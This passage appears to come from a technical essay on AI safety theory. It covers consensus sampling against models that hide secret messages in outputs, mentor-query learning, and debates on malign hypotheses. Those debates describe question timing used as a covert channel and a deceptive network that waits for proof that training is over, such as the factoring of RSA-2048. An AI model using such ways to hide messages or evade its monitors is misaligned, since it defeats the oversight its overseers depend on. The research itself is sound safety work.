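The teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence. The teacher therefore used most of its budget on the first few empty turns and very little on later ones. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation.

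If human teachers behaved this way in even one conversation in 22,000, the policy would be within 10 nats of human behavior. Cohen and colleagues think this frequency is implausibly high, so the teacher's behavior had probably diverged further from that of humans than from that of the original Mixtral model. A separate language model compared transcripts and chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89%.

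Lengthening the conversation without raising the divergence budget did not make silence less frequent, although it lowered the divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence. The experiment confirms that an agent can, with little divergence, steer an imitator into a simple behavior that the imitated people wouldn't show. It doesn't confirm the theory's claim that such behaviors are simple because they maximize reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

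Their remedy is an imitator that follows the top-set rule, but nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate that rule. An ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to endorse using one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine several models when a designer has reason to believe that some of them are safe but doesn't know which. The method is meant for harms that no inspection of an answer can reveal, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a hidden vulnerability in a long program.

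If two models independently produced the same answer, using it would be defensible even if one of them were malicious, because the other produced it too. Long answers almost never match exactly, so consensus sampling compares probabilities instead. The designer has k models, sets s to the number assumed safe, and chooses a limit R on the number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
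2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Output the answer with probability (mean of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (mean of all k probabilities). Otherwise, discard it.

After R discarded answers, the system abstains.

Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 to a candidate answer, and s is 2. The mean of the two lowest is 0.015 and the mean of all three is 0.11, so the system outputs the candidate with a probability of about 14%. If the third model had hidden a message in the answer, the other two would probably give it a far smaller probability, and the system would almost certainly discard it.

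#### Why the risk stays low

Let f(y) be the mean of all k probabilities for an answer y, and g(y) the mean of the s lowest. Steps 1 and 2 produce y with probability f(y), and step 3 outputs it with probability g(y)/f(y), so one attempt outputs y with probability

f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

The s lowest probabilities for y can't add up to more than the probabilities from any particular group of s models, and that includes the safest s. Summing over all unsafe answers, a single attempt outputs something unsafe with a probability no greater than the mean risk of the safest s models. With at most R attempts,

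risk ≤ R × mean risk of the safest s models.

The other k − s models do not appear in this limit, so they may be as malicious as they like.

Now let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers. This is the probability that one attempt outputs anything at all, and it measures how much the models overlap. The system abstains when R independent attempts all fail, so

probability of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R.

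If the safe models have an average risk of one in a million and R is 20, the combined system's risk is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. The system abstains 1.2% of the time when Z = 0.2 and 82% of the time when Z = 0.01.

Raising R reduces abstention, and the risk does not keep growing in proportion to R. Even with unlimited attempts, the system's risk is at most 1/Z times the mean risk of the safest s models, which is a factor of 5 when Z = 0.2 and 100 when Z = 0.01. The bound with R is useful because the designer can set R without knowing Z.

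Kalai and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. If a system never abstains and its output distribution is not proportional to g, it must give some answer a higher probability than a system that samples in proportion to g. If that answer is unsafe and the s models that give it the lowest probability are the safe ones, the system multiplies their risk by more than 1/Z. Abstaining a certain share of the time reduces the multiplier by the same share, so a method with a lower worst-case multiplier has to abstain more often.

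The guarantee suits harms that a safe model rarely produces. Kalai (2025), in a talk with the same title as the paper, pointed out that if models have a 5% chance of yielding to a malicious prompt, a bound of 10 times that is not very useful. A safe model is much less likely than that to hide a secret message by accident.

Malicious models can still affect which of R samples from the safe models is output, or whether any is. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so their influence on each answer is at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 4.4 bits for R = 20. Over 1,000 answers, that could add up to about 4,400 bits, enough for a short message.

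#### Experiments and overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures from the image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would produce a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never produced one on the thirty prompts tested. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3, and none with R = 4.

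This was an easy test, since the two safe sources had the same distribution. The malicious source also gave probability 1 to its own pictures and 0 to all others, so Z was about one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The observed rates are consistent with these predictions, given only thirty prompts. Zero unsafe pictures out of thirty is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

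In a second experiment, the answers were strings of 64 random bits, and a malicious source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. Consensus sampling could do little to suppress a one-bit message, which a random string contains half the time anyway. Longer messages were rarer under the safe sources, and consensus sampling suppressed them more strongly.

Language models are harder to combine because they may overlap very little. Suppose each of two models puts 1% of its probability at each word on words the other would never use. The overlap after 500 words is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, and after 1,000 words it is 0.004%. Kalai and colleagues hope real models overlap more, since a model continuing a text tends to keep its conventions. They also suggest using short, tightly specified answers, or having large models give hints to a small model that writes the final answer. A small model would be less able to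 hide anything.

The guarantee against frequent abstention requires a majority of safe models, because malicious models could otherwise prevent an answer even when the safe models overlap well. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is about 12% for R = 20.

### One good source among forty-one

We can treat the forty-one surviving hypotheses in the shared example as forty-one models. Only the true one is safe, so the designer should set s to 1.

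In Case A, the forty malign hypotheses give the catastrophic action probability 1 and the right action probability 0. The true hypothesis gives the catastrophic action probability 0. The lowest probability for each action is therefore 0, so the system outputs neither and abstains however large R is. It also abstains in every deviating round of Case B. When hypotheses predict with certainty, s = 1 is thus the unanimity rule. The bound on risk holds, but any one malign hypothesis can force an abstention in any round.

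With s = 2, the chance of outputting an action on each attempt depends on its two lowest probabilities. In Case B, the right action has one 0 (from the lone dissenter) and forty 1s, so each attempt outputs it with probability one half, and ten attempts are almost always enough. In Case A, the catastrophic action has the same probabilities, so it is output just as often.

| Assumed number of safe sources | Case A | Case B |
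|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | Always abstains | Abstains in all forty deviating rounds |
| s = 2, R = 10 | Catastrophe, 99.9% | Right action, 99.9% |

Overestimating the number of safe sources by one is enough to turn certain safety into near-certain catastrophe. Like the unanimity rule, the method ignores prior weights. It depends on how many sources there are and how many of them are safe.

Consensus sampling also does not learn from one round to the next. If a mentor answers whenever the system abstains, and the designer removes every source that the answer refutes, the system with s = 1 works like enumeration. Without these removals, a single source that always predicts nonsense with certainty can make it abstain forever.

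When hypotheses give probabilities, the method resembles the top-set rule. With s = 1 and R = 1, its probability of outputting an action is the lowest that any source gives that action, as with the top-set imitator and its kept hypotheses. The driving agent whose two hypotheses agreed on at least 60% for braking and 10% for steering would again abstain 30% of the time. A second attempt would reduce abstention to 9% and raise the probability of steering from 10% to 13%, within the limit of twice the safer source's probability.

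### Reliable Consensus Sampling

A system that often abstains is of limited use if nobody is there to answer. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, first posted in December 2025. It makes the same R attempts but remembers the answers it discards. If all R fail, it enters a "trace phase":

1. Keep the discarded answers that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them.
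2. For each of these, set aside the s lowest probabilities and add up the rest.
3. Output the answer with the largest sum.

The system therefore always answers, and its definition of a usable response includes the phrase "although it may be risky".

The risk has a second term, because an answer now comes out in cases where the original method would have abstained:

risk ≤ R × mean risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × probability that the trace phase gives an unsafe answer.

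Cui and colleagues assume that more than half of the models are safe, that Z is above zero, and that R is large enough to make (1 − Z)^R negligible. The last assumption matters most. In the earlier example, with R = 20 and a safe risk of one in a million, the first term is 0.002%. If the trace phase could always give an unsafe answer, the second term would add 1.2% when Z = 0.2 and 82% when Z = 0.01.

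In their experiments, (1 − Z)^R was far from negligible. They built safe models from the output probabilities of three small language models, simulated unsafe ones by perturbing those probabilities, and ran each test 8,000 times. The ordinary method abstained in 72% of runs with a safe majority, so its successor must have entered the trace phase about that often. The table gives averages over all their settings, and I calculated the share of answers from unsafe models as the remainder.

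| Situation | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Safe majority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues report a large improvement in the "safe rate", the share of answers that come from safe models. This measure counts an abstention as a failure. If a mentor takes over after each abstention, the share of answers from unsafe models matters more. The new method roughly doubles that share. The safe rate also records only which model an answer came from, so it can't show how many answers were harmful.

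They add a feedback step for when someone later finds that an answer was unsafe. The system then stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability, at least for similar tasks. In their simulations, the model singled out this way was unsafe about 90% of the time. Such feedback would come too late in Case A.

Case A also violates the assumption of a safe majority. With s = 1, the system always discards every candidate, and the trace phase then has to output one of them. If that phase breaks ties at random, it outputs the catastrophic action with probability 40/41.

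## When an agent can ask rarely and still avoid catastrophe

In Christiano's symmetric case, an agent has to ask about every decision because any mistake could be fatal and an answer about one decision reveals nothing about the next. Real situations usually resemble earlier ones. A driver who has braked for a hundred cyclists has a good idea of what to do about the next. Plaut and colleagues built this resemblance into their model of learning from a mentor. They proved that resemblance alone isn't enough for an agent to ask rarely and stay safe, and found a further condition under which the agent can do both.

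### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts on its own or asks a mentor who follows a fixed policy. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, that chance is only 37%.

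The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds with a query to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. Ordinary learning theory requires only a low average loss per round, and a single fatal mistake barely changes that average.

Since the agent never sees a payoff, it can only transfer what the mentor did in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this reasonable local generalization. Suppose the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation x′. Then

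change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where the comparison is with what the mentor would do in x, and L is a fixed number. If L is 1 and the distance is 0.01, copying the mentor's earlier action adds at most one percentage point of risk.

### Many small mistakes

Local generalization keeps the harm from some mistakes small, but an agent can still make too many of them. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent's queries grow more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations are random draws from the interval between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows all of them in advance.

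The proof divides the interval into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is safe only at the edges of the section. Its risk rises steadily toward the middle, as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others.

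Suppose L is 1, there are 20,000 sections, and the agent may ask 10,000 questions in a million rounds. At least half the sections never get a question. About 500,000 rounds fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong guess has an average 1 in 80,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so after 250,000 of them the agent has about a 4% chance of having avoided it. With 1,000 questions and 2,000 sections, that chance would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

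There must be more sections than questions but fewer sections than rounds. With too few sections, the agent can ask once in each. With a million sections in a million rounds, each section is so narrow that an agent guessing every time would survive with a probability of about 88%.

The construction works only if any pattern of right actions across the sections is possible for the mentor. The number of sections grows with T, so the VC dimension of the set of possible mentors grows without limit.

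### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The positive result therefore limits how complicated the mentor can be. The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and one of two conditions holds:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose every situation.
- The class has finite VC dimension and the situations are "smoothed". The adversary then chooses only a distribution for each situation, and no region may get more than a fixed multiple of the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. This stops the adversary from aiming at an exact point.

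Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm drives both the regret and the query rate to zero. It starts with equal weights on a finite list of policies that approximates the class. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes. (In a round with a random question, use a policy that matches the answer if the list has one.)
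3. Among the recorded situations in which the mentor took that same action, find the nearest.
4. If it is farther away than a threshold r, ask the mentor and record the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The third step compares the present only with situations in which the mentor took the proposed action. By local generalization, a wrong action that passes the check adds a risk of at most L × r, so the total regret is at most L × r times the number of mistakes. The random questions keep that number low by reducing the weight of policies that often disagree with the mentor.

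A smaller r makes each mistake cheaper but requires more questions, because it takes about 1/rⁿ recorded situations to cover an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues fix r before the first round, according to how long the agent will run:

r = T^(−2/(2n+1))

With this choice, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/(2n+1)). Multiplying it by r gives the total regret, which shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), so a longer run contains more mistakes but less total risk. The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)).

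The table shows what these powers of T imply. It leaves out L, logarithmic factors, and the dimension of the policy class, so the entries indicate trends more than actual values.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Rounds (T) | Threshold r | Mistakes | Added risk of catastrophe | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 0.00000001 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
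| 10 | 1 million | 0.27 | 2 | 52% | 72% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 0.07 | 4 | 27% | 52% |

With ten numbers per situation, the agent still asks about half the time after a trillion rounds.

For situations on a line, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler method with no hidden constants. It divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each, and repeats the mentor's answer there until it has used the interval for a set number of rounds. It then splits the interval and asks in any half that has no answer yet. Suppose the mentor's policy is a single cut-off between 0 and 1, and L is 1. Over a million rounds, the method asks in at most 5% of rounds and adds at most 4% to the risk of catastrophe. Over a trillion rounds, these limits fall to 0.05% and 0.04%. They hold even if an adversary chooses every situation, although this class of mentors has an infinite Littlestone dimension. If the mentor's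 policy instead had 20,000 separate sections, as in the impossibility example, the limit on added risk over a million rounds would be 400, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Rewards and irreversible choices

An agent could avoid catastrophe but achieve little else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some choices are permanent.

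Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two doors that are indistinguishable beforehand, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Many earlier guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent returns to the start after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with what was still possible from its current position, so an agent stuck behind the bad door counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent from the same place, let each run for T rounds, and compare their total rewards.

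Their proof has three steps:

1. Take any learner that does well when it sees the right answer in every round. Let it learn only from k randomly timed answers. Its limit on mistakes grows by a factor of about T/k.
2. Add the check for unfamiliar situations. Mistakes are now cheap as well as rare, so the total risk of catastrophe approaches zero.
3. Apply the same algorithm, unchanged, to the world with rewards. Its total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the limit from step 2.

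The third step works because the algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving to one situation or another. The factor of about T arises because a single irreversible error can reduce the reward in every later round.

The threshold is now T^(−1/(n+1)). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, both the average shortfall per round and the query rate fall as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 1 and a trillion rounds, both are around 0.1%. With n = 10, halving the query rate requires a run about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues describe their rates as barely better than linear when n is large, and suggest that recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of queries.

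### Kosoy's delegating agent

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already given a way to act safely in a world with irreversible choices without using a measure of similarity. It assumes finitely many situations and a finite number N of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, behaves.

The advisor has to satisfy two conditions in every situation:

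- It never takes an action that permanently loses long-run value. Kosoy calls a situation that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve a trap.
- It takes some long-run optimal action with a probability greater than κ (kappa), which may be small.

The advisor may otherwise be mediocre. If it might take an action, however rarely, the action leads into no trap. The agent uses this fact as its safety test:

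1. Start with equal weight on all N hypotheses.
2. At regular intervals, draw a hypothesis according to its posterior weight and adopt the policy that would be best if it were true.
3. Before each action, check whether every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it. If one doesn't, delegate to the advisor.
4. Update the weights after each round, and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a cut-off λ (lambda).

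Each time the agent delegates, it learns something about which hypothesis is true. There is a limited amount to learn, so the expected number of delegations is also limited. With N hypotheses, it is at most ln N ÷ (λ × κ), up to a constant factor. For N = 41, λ = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, this expression is about 37,000. The risk of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most λ × (N − 1), which is 4% for the same values.

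Kosoy measures how far ahead the agent plans by its effective horizon, the number of future rounds it takes into account. When she lowers λ at the right rate as the horizon grows, the agent's average loss per round relative to the best possible policy falls as horizon^(−1/4), and her limit on delegations grows only as horizon^(1/4). The agent can therefore far outperform its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will nearly match its mentor.

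The bound on regret grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so it is barely informative even over a horizon of N⁶ rounds. With 41 hypotheses and two actions, the formula requires a horizon of more than 200 billion rounds, even if ordinary mistakes do almost no harm. With a million hypotheses, N⁶ is 10³⁶.

The first condition on the advisor is also demanding. In an earlier essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy called a version of it unrealistic for humans. If an unrelated disaster is already possible, every delay carries some risk of permanent loss, so an advisor who never loses long-run value must already know how to prevent the disaster. Kosoy eventually wanted to use the agent to prevent disasters its operators can't prevent themselves, and this condition rules that out. She then derived a bound for an advisor who may make harmful errors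 at a low rate while such a danger lasts but makes none after it has passed.

### What happens to malign hypotheses

Kosoy's agent treats malign hypotheses much as the top-set rule does. Suppose it starts with the true hypothesis and the forty malign ones, each about both the advisor and the world, and a λ low enough to keep the true one. In Case A, where the forty deviate together, only the true hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the catastrophic action, but that is enough to make the agent delegate if it would otherwise take that action. In Case B, where they deviate one at a time, the hypothesis that deviates in each round rules out the right action, so the agent delegates in all forty rounds. The general limit on delegations also grows at least linearly with N, since λ has to be below 1/N and the limit is therefore always more than N ln N.

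Plaut and colleagues' agent does better in both cases. Suppose its list contains the same 41 policies with equal weights, and the mentor has never taken the catastrophic action. In Case A, the agent picks a malign policy with probability 40/41. The proposed action has no precedent, so the agent asks. If it picks the true policy instead, the right action may be familiar, and the agent can safely take it. In Case B, it picks the lone dissenter in about one of the forty rounds, so the deviations cause about one extra question instead of forty. (The random questions and those about unfamiliar situations come on top of this.)

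The policies' weights hardly matter for safety. Even if malign policies outweighed the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, the agent would take an action only if the mentor had taken it in a similar situation. If local generalization holds, such an action is nearly harmless. Christiano's argument for linear growth doesn't apply here, because local generalization rules out fatal mistakes in familiar situations.

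The guarantee rests on two assumptions, and the set of all computer programs violates one of them, the limit on complexity. For any finite list of situations and any pattern of actions, some program contains that pattern as a lookup table. The set's VC dimension is therefore infinite, and the set includes every mentor in the impossibility proof.

Limiting program length makes the Littlestone dimension finite, because a set of N policies for yes-or-no decisions has dimension at most log₂ N. For programs of up to a trillion bits, the size Christiano had in mind, the dimension could be around a trillion. This is far smaller than the number of programs, but the regret bound grows in proportion to the dimension. The agent would need more than 10³⁶ rounds before the bound fell below 1 with n = 1, and more than 10²⁵² with n = 10.

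Local generalization is an assumption about the world and the mentor rather than a restriction on the hypotheses, so a rich hypothesis set can't violate it. But an adversarial hypothesis can exploit any place where the assumption fails. Suppose the mentor gave penicillin to one patient, and a second patient's chart is nearly identical but has an extra line recording a penicillin allergy. If the distance measure treats every line alike, a malign policy can propose penicillin for the second patient, and the agent will treat the proposal as familiar.

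One could describe this formally as a very large L. If a distance of 0.001 can separate a safe action from a fatal one, L is at least 1,000, and the threshold r has to be below 0.001 to offer any protection in that round. The formula for r reaches that level after about 32,000 rounds when n = 1, and after more than 10³¹ when n = 10. If one mistake anywhere can be fatal, no L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that in this case an agent that rarely queries can't avoid catastrophe in general, even with finite VC dimension and smoothed situations.

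A better distance measure would put the two patients far apart. Plaut and colleagues (2025) make a similar point using X-rays. If cancer risk jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, a good encoding would not treat a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot as similar. They stress that the agent needs neither the encoding nor L, only the distance to the nearest relevant precedent. However, their proof assumes the agent computes this distance perfectly. They compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

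For a machine with a few sensors and well-understood physics, engineers might be able to supply such a measure, and the method would then protect against malign hypotheses. For an agent that reads medical records or runs commands on a server, the assumption mostly replaces the problem of estimating δ or ε with the problem of knowing which small differences between situations can be deadly. Learning the measure from data could bring back the original difficulty, because a learned measure might fit every comparison so far and then rate a dangerous situation as familiar.

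## When asking is unsafe or hypotheses cannot be compared

The rules that rely on a mentor assume that asking a question does no harm beyond the time it takes. Kosoy listed this among the assumptions of her margin rule and invited people to doubt it. Most of the rules also need an agent that holds several hypotheses at once and notices when they disagree, and it isn't obvious that neural networks learn that way.

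### A question at the wrong moment

Abram Demski, who wrote *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objected that a cautious rule lets malign hypotheses control when the agent asks its mentor for help, because any of them can force a question by disagreeing with the rest. A malign hypothesis could do this when the mentor is likely to answer badly, or when the interruption itself does harm. His deliberately silly example is a self-driving car that asks for help during a difficult evasive maneuver.

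Keeping the agent somewhere safe until it has finished learning would not solve this, because the unanimity rule limits how many questions the agent asks but not when it asks them. Demski noted that if the hypotheses are programs of up to l bits, the best limit on how long learning takes is the "busy beaver" of l, the longest time that any program of that length can run before it stops. This grows faster than any computable function, so a question can come at any point while the agent is operating.

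Cohen replied that an imitator learns what its mentor does when called upon. If a driver who takes over without warning would crash, every accurate hypothesis about that driver predicts the crash, and the imitator crashes without asking. A malign hypothesis that forces a question at that moment therefore does not make the outcome worse.

Cohen's proposed remedy is to warn the mentor in advance. A driver could sit in a simulator that shows what the car sees. A few seconds before a question might come, an alert would tell the driver to start driving as if in control. Cohen thought a driver with five seconds of preparation would crash about as rarely as anyone else. Some alerts would be false alarms, but a small team could stand by for many cars.

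Demski doubted that this procedure was airtight. Cohen's argument also depends on the fairness condition, under which neither the world nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. The condition fails if a car slows down while it waits for an answer, or if false alarms wear out the driver. Asking might then cause a crash that the mentor would have avoided by driving the whole way. Cohen acknowledged that his theory assumes fairness, but argued that in practice the computer rarely has a major influence on what a mentor does.

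Kosoy pointed out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are different physical events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. A hypothesis could also do harm through the physical side effects of running it, whatever it predicts, so no threshold on predictions protects against this. Some known attacks, for example, corrupt a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighboring cells. The best defense Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

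### The timing of a question as a message

Demski also worried that malign hypotheses could use the timing of questions to communicate with the outside world. Cohen answered that each hypothesis can do this only once, because the false prediction that triggers the question also eliminates it. A question in round 469,712 conveys about twenty bits, and he doubted that anyone could cause a disaster with so few. He also offered to add random questions, with a one-in-a-million chance each round. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any output it controls.

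The twenty-bit figure applies to a single hypothesis. If the forty malign hypotheses in the shared example worked together, the timing of forty questions in a million rounds could carry about 640 bits, enough for a sentence of eighty letters. Cohen thought that any hypothesis outside the scheme could garble the message by forcing another question.

His claim that each hypothesis gets only one chance also assumes a mentor who never acts at random. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin between two actions, and one malign hypothesis predicts 60% and 40% while the others predict 50% each. Under the top-set rule, the agent asks with probability 10%. Each answer lowers the malign hypothesis's weight by only about 0.03 bits on average, because the answer is almost as likely under that hypothesis as under the true one. With α = 0.0001, a malign hypothesis starting with 2.5% of the posterior could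 trigger about 270 questions before dropping out of the kept set. It could therefore signal repeatedly, though noisily, since only one attempt in ten produces a question.

### Many agents asking at once

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano raised a different danger, that many aligned systems following the same cautious rule might all stop and wait at the same time. Copies of an agent share a prior, so a situation that makes one of them ask will probably make the others ask too. In Case A, where the malign hypotheses deviate together, a single query keeps one agent safe, but a thousand copies would send a thousand queries at once. If the copies share data, the first answer lets all of them resume, but someone has to give it in time.

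An ordinary version of this occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power outage knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks, according to Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog led to delays that added to the congestion.

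According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. In such a jam, an answer to one car may be useless until another car has moved, so assisting each car separately may fail.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks one question an hour, and each answer takes an operator 30 seconds. Nine operators can keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask every two minutes, the fleet needs 250 operators. A designer who used Chow's rule would have based the penalty for abstaining on a normal day, when a question takes half a minute of someone's time. During the blackout, each question also delays the answers to all the others. Cohen's small team of standby drivers would have the same problem.

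Kosoy's answer was to start with a single AI project and have it work out how to organize the rest, instead of supervising trillions of robots this way. That could work for the one system she had in mind, but it doesn't help a company that already has cars on the road.

### Operators who relax the threshold

Frequent interruptions give operators a reason to change the rule. After the blackout, Waymo began updating its fleet to give the cars more context about regional outages, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo knew what had caused the requests and could address it.

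In Case B, where the malign hypotheses deviate one at a time, the questions would look like a waste of time to the operators, because the mentor's first thirty-nine answers all confirm what most of the surviving weight already predicted. Suppose the agent uses the top-set rule with α = 0.01, and the operators respond by doubling α to 0.02. The change is safe after sixteen answers but not after ten, when thirty malign hypotheses remain and the true one has only 1/61 of the weight, or 1.6%. The true hypothesis then drops out of the kept set, and the thirty can deviate together without triggering a question.

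The operators can't easily tell which situation they are in. The surviving hypotheses have all predicted perfectly, so the operators can't use the record to determine how many are malign.

### Training that produces one hypothesis

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures how wrong the network's predictions are, adjusts each of its parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The result is a single network, with no ranked list of alternatives.

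Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", considered this a serious gap in Cohen's proposal. In his exchange with Cohen and Kosoy, he compared gradient descent to picking the one hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. He thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. He also expected developers to keep using gradient descent however much computing power they had, because it is much more efficient.

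In the shared example, each malign hypothesis has twice the weight of the true one, so a learner that keeps only the top hypothesis keeps a malign one. It has no other hypothesis to compare this one with, so it never detects a disagreement and never asks.

Kosoy saw no sharp divide between the two kinds of learning. Any learner that does well with limited data must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense, she argued, and she suggested several ways to recover more than one hypothesis:

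- Train several networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree.
- Add noise to the training, so that a varied population of networks develops.
- For each prediction, train another network to predict the opposite. If it learns almost as quickly, or needs parameters that are hardly any larger, the data have not settled the question.

Hubinger called this progress but expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated errors, and more so as they get larger.

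Demski had estimated how many training runs such an ensemble would need. If 10% of runs produce a safe model, he thought about ten would give a high chance of including one, and if only 0.01% do, it would take about 10,000. At the 10% rate, ten independent runs would give a 65% chance, and 44 would give a 99% chance. But Demski thought the runs would mostly succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance would stay at 10% for any number of runs.

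Cohen argued that any system intelligent enough to do science must already generate diverse hypotheses. His method only requires the system to keep the runners-up, so he did not intend to train a network thousands of times. Demski objected that the successive versions of a network within one training run are too similar for their agreement to mean much. Cohen agreed that he had solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoners, and said the remaining practical problem was how to extract diverse models from a neural network.

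Even if someone finds one, the agent has to run those models every time it acts. Christiano expected an efficient predictor to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so comparing alternatives would multiply the computation per prediction by about ε/δ. This is a factor of 80 in the shared example, and a ratio of 2^100 would make the comparison impossible.

Kosoy answered that a malign hypothesis already does something similar with reasonable resources, since it has to track both its own world and the one it is attacking. Christiano replied that the malign hypothesis only has to consider a short list, whereas the learner needs a distribution broad enough to include the truth. Kosoy hoped for a transitivity principle under which a learner that finds one hypothesis also finds any hypothesis that the first one has found. A malign hypothesis that had found the truth would then lead the learner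 to it. She had no proof of this principle but did not think it implausible.

### Practicing on artificial worlds

Kosoy also sketched a way to avoid running an ensemble, which is to train one network to recognize when it should abstain. The network practices on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior with a limit on computing time. In each round, it either abstains and scores 0, or gives each outcome i a probability pᵢ. If the true probability is qᵢ, its score is

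1 − (1 − a) × the largest value of (pᵢ + b) ÷ (qᵢ + b),

where a and b are small positive numbers. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.001. A perfect prediction scores 0.1. A prediction that gives 50% to something impossible scores about −450, which cancels out 4,500 perfect predictions. The network therefore does best by answering only when it is very unlikely to overstate the probability of any outcome by much.

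A malign part of the network would have trouble attacking during this practice because it would have little information about the real world, and its errors would do no damage. Kosoy estimated that practicing in n artificial worlds, each for as long as the planned deployment, would reduce the chance of failure to roughly 1/n. Reducing the risk to one in a million would thus take about a million deployments' worth of practice. She called this overhead prohibitive but not exponential.

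Hubinger objected that a high score in training doesn't show what objective a network has learned. A deceptive network could behave well until it sees proof that training is over, such as the factors of RSA-2048, which trainers can't fake because nobody has publicly factored that 617-digit number. Kosoy answered that if the real world is a draw from the same prior that generated the artificial worlds, nothing distinguishes training from deployment. Hubinger thought a competitive system would have to read the internet, where it could learn what year it is and how closely people are watching it. He agreed that under her assumption the difficulty would lie in realizability, but seriously questioned whether that assumption would ever hold in practice.

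### A predictor nobody can look inside

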